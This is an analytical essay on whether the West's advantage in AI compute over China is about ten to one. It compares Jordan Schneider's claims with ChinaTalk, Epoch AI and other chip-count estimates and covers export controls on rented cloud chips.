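Schneider prefers the compute ratio to the lag. The ratio is the AI computing power available outside China divided by the amount available to China. In July 2026 he told Mallaby that it was "10, 12 to 1". According to the notes to Unsupervised Learning's December 2025 podcast, *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*, the West has a 10-to-15-fold advantage in advanced chips, though this is the podcast's summary, not a quotation from him.

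Schneider's argument starts from the older view that advantages in data and algorithms will even out, since rivals can copy or steal them. Heim explained in ChinaTalk's January 2025 episode that training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file of a few terabytes or less. Theft is attractive because a thief who gets the file can skip much of the expense.

A thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Schneider told Mallaby that serving a model to many users takes far more compute than training it. In the earlier episode with Heim, he pointed out that newer models, which may "think" for minutes before answering, increase the demand further. He concludes that what a country gains from AI depends on how much AI it can run.

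To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose countries A and B have identical models, but A has 10 million chips and B has one million. Each chip can complete 100 tasks a day. If both countries use all their chips to serve users, A completes a billion tasks a day and B completes 100 million. If each sets aside 200,000 chips to train its next model, A has 9.8 million left and B has 800,000, so A completes 12.25 times as many tasks. If B steals the next model and does no training, A still completes 9.8 times as many.

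Schneider applied the same reasoning to hacking. He said that even if a future Kimi K4 were exactly as good as Claude, China's Ministry of State Security would have at least ten times fewer chips to attack with.

Ten times as many tasks may not bring ten times the benefit, though, because a country short of chips can do its most valuable work first. It also matters whether China is actually short of chips. Miller told ChinaTalk in the January 2025 episode that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in America, which suggested either that China had enough chips or that few customers wanted them.

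### Giving models away

By the summer of 2026 the shortage was easier to see. According to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added more.

Schneider thinks this kind of problem will eventually make it hard for Chinese labs to keep pace. He told Mallaby that the labs began releasing open-weight models because their models were not good enough to sell and nobody would have tried them otherwise. Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech that July, but Schneider said the labs had arrived at the strategy without a plan. Lily Ottinger, a ChinaTalk writer who had visited several labs, saw another motive. Chinese researchers told her they had learned a lot from open-source software and wanted to give something back.

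A lab that gives its model away leaves much of the income to the cloud companies that run it. Schneider told ChinaTalk that Anthropic was worth about a trillion dollars partly because it had enough compute to deploy its models and charge for them. He thought Moonshot would need to sell something to keep growing, unless investors or the Chinese government funded it. Heim had already argued in 2025 that a lab with fewer chips can serve fewer users, so it earns less and can buy fewer chips for its next model.

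Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. But low revenue has not stopped Chinese labs so far, and American labs have also depended on investors. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu were spending two to three times their revenue. Zhang said on ChinaTalk that DeepSeek has raised about $7.5 billion from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and state funds. Schneider conceded that Chinese labs "may just not need to have a business", though he was "a little skeptical".

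### Why the lag hadn't grown

In the same ChinaTalk conversation, Zakaria objected that if compute is so important, China's shortage should have left its models further and further behind, and it hadn't. He asked whether Chinese labs were using chips in Malaysia, or whether the theory was "cope".

Schneider replied that the problem was "a business model thing as much as it is a training run thing". Even if Chinese labs kept up by fast following, they would be at a disadvantage in deploying their models, earning money from them and spreading AI through the economy.

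This gives up much of the original case for export controls. If a country can stay about six months behind with a tenth of the compute, the compute ratio is a poor guide to the lag. Schneider can still make a different claim, that the ratio is a good guide to how much AI each side can use.

Zakaria also suggested that customers might settle for a cheap Chinese model that was nearly as good, leaving both American and Chinese labs without profit. "I think they'll figure it out," Schneider said. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that in that case AI might improve more slowly, but the world outside China would still have ten times as many AI agents at work, and their users would no longer be paying extra to fund the labs' research. He said the point of AI was to raise productivity, not to make money for labs.

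### Chinese models on American clouds

Mallaby objected that a Chinese open-weight model doesn't need Chinese chips. An American company can run Kimi K3 on an American cloud, and if it does that instead of paying OpenAI or Anthropic, those labs lose income.

Schneider agreed that this was a significant long-term threat to the American labs' business. He separated the threat from the compute ratio, which he called "a 10 year net assessment thing". He thought customers could still get better value from the American models for the moment, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would set their prices to keep it that way.

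Sales figures from that summer mostly support him. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July 2026, and OpenAI's reached $40 billion in August. But Chinese models' share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June, according to Bloomberg data cited by the investment firm Evli.

Mallaby's point does little to weaken the argument about chips. An American firm that runs Kimi K3 uses American compute, and its own customers benefit. But this could reduce the income that pays for the next American frontier model, so it threatens the lag in months more than the ratio of chips.

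### Checking the ratio

Schneider told Mallaby that ChinaTalk had "run the numbers". In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had published a count by Zakaria, who converted every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a model that first shipped in 2022. He estimated China's supply as follows:

- 460,000 bought legally from abroad
- 452,000 smuggled
- 904,000 made by Chinese companies
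- about 1.03 million rented in data centres abroad

That comes to 2.8 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. The ratio depends on whether the rented chips count as China's:

Without rented chips: (20 − 1.8) / 1.8 ≈ 10

With rented chips: (20 − 2.8) / 2.8 ≈ 6

Schneider's ratio of "10, 12 to 1" matches only the calculation that excludes rented chips, but he told Mallaby that it included access to cloud computing. Unless ChinaTalk had newer numbers by July, then by his own definition he was overstating the Western advantage.

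The count is also very uncertain. Zakaria's 90% range for the total was 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the ratio could be anywhere from about three to about ten. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need. He also reached 2.8 million, but called his method less precise than Zakaria's.

Smuggling is one source of doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using 660,000 instead of Zakaria's figure lowers the ratio that excludes rented chips to about nine.

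H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, but Schneider's argument is mainly about serving users, which depends heavily on memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory. Zakaria counted them as only 224,000 H100s, while noting that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would reduce the US-to-China ratio, excluding rented chips, from ten to about six.

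Other estimates vary just as widely, largely because they count different things. For 2024, the AI Futures Project put America's share of advanced AI chips at 75% and China's at 15%. In Epoch AI's customs-based data since 2022, 72% of AI compute went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That comparison shows how much compute each side has put in one place, but it is weak evidence about national totals.

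| Estimate | What it counts | Advantage over China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 | Chips held, by country | About 6 to 1 |
| Unsupervised Learning, December 2025 | "Advanced chips" | 10–15 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China | About 10 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China or rented abroad | About 6 to 1 |
| Schneider, July 2026 | Chip supply and cloud access | 10 or 12 to 1 |
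| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Chips made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips delivered since 2022, by country | About 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | One large site on each side | About 14 to 1 |

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Rented chips make the largest difference to ChinaTalk's count, and until late 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent them legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. If each B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, that contract alone provides nearly half as much computing power as Horinger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that cloud companies offered for rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025.

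Washington moved to restrict this on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. If the rule cut off everything in Zakaria's rented category, the ratio would rise from six to ten, close to Schneider's July figure. It is too early to know how much the rule will cut off.

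The rule may also provide a better answer to Zakaria than Schneider's. In November 2026 the *Business Times* article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas chips entirely. If they are right, those chips were one reason the lag had stayed short.

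### The five-year forecast

Schneider expects the ratio to stay between 10 and 13 to one for the next five years. He told Mallaby that this was one of the few things he felt confident predicting three to five years ahead, because analysts can count the factories and tools. The ratio compares the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel with Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC.

Schneider had done similar arithmetic in autumn 2025 with Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. McGuire started from a tenfold American lead in chip production, though he thought the lead could be 50- or 100-fold. He expected the difference in quality between the two sides' best chips to grow six or seven times in two years. Schneider found this "very compelling" and added that China had overtaken weak or distracted Western competitors in solar panels and electric cars,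 but in AI chips it faced companies attracting huge amounts of the world's capital.

If the forecast is about production, it looks too cautious. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider, with Huawei's output equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

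Counting factories can therefore mislead. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to them. But Huawei couldn't turn those processors into finished chips without enough memory.

A forecast of the compute China can use depends heavily on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That is more than everything in Zakaria's count. Schneider thought Beijing might turn such chips down to protect its own chipmakers, but this is a guess about politics that nobody can derive from counting tools.

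China's chip supply would have to grow rapidly even to keep the ratio steady. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that pace, China's supply would have to grow nearly a hundredfold in five years.

### Is the new measure harder to refute?

In the short run, a compute ratio is harder to prove wrong than an estimate in months. One strong Chinese release can disprove an estimate in months, as Kimi K3 nearly did, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. Schneider was already stressing compute in the January 2025 episode, so he did not adopt the measure to explain Kimi K3 away. His forecast also gives a range and a period, so it could still be proved wrong.

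To test it, though, he would have to specify what he is counting, because the estimates for 2026 already run from six to 25. He is aware of this problem, and asked McGuire whether to compare Huawei's production with Nvidia's, count only the chips in America, or count only those that American cloud companies own. But with Mallaby, he did not separate production from cloud access.

His larger claim, that the country with more compute will gain more from AI, is harder to check. He has said that productivity is what matters, but he has not said what result would change his mind. It might be China getting as large a productivity boost as America from a tenth of the compute.
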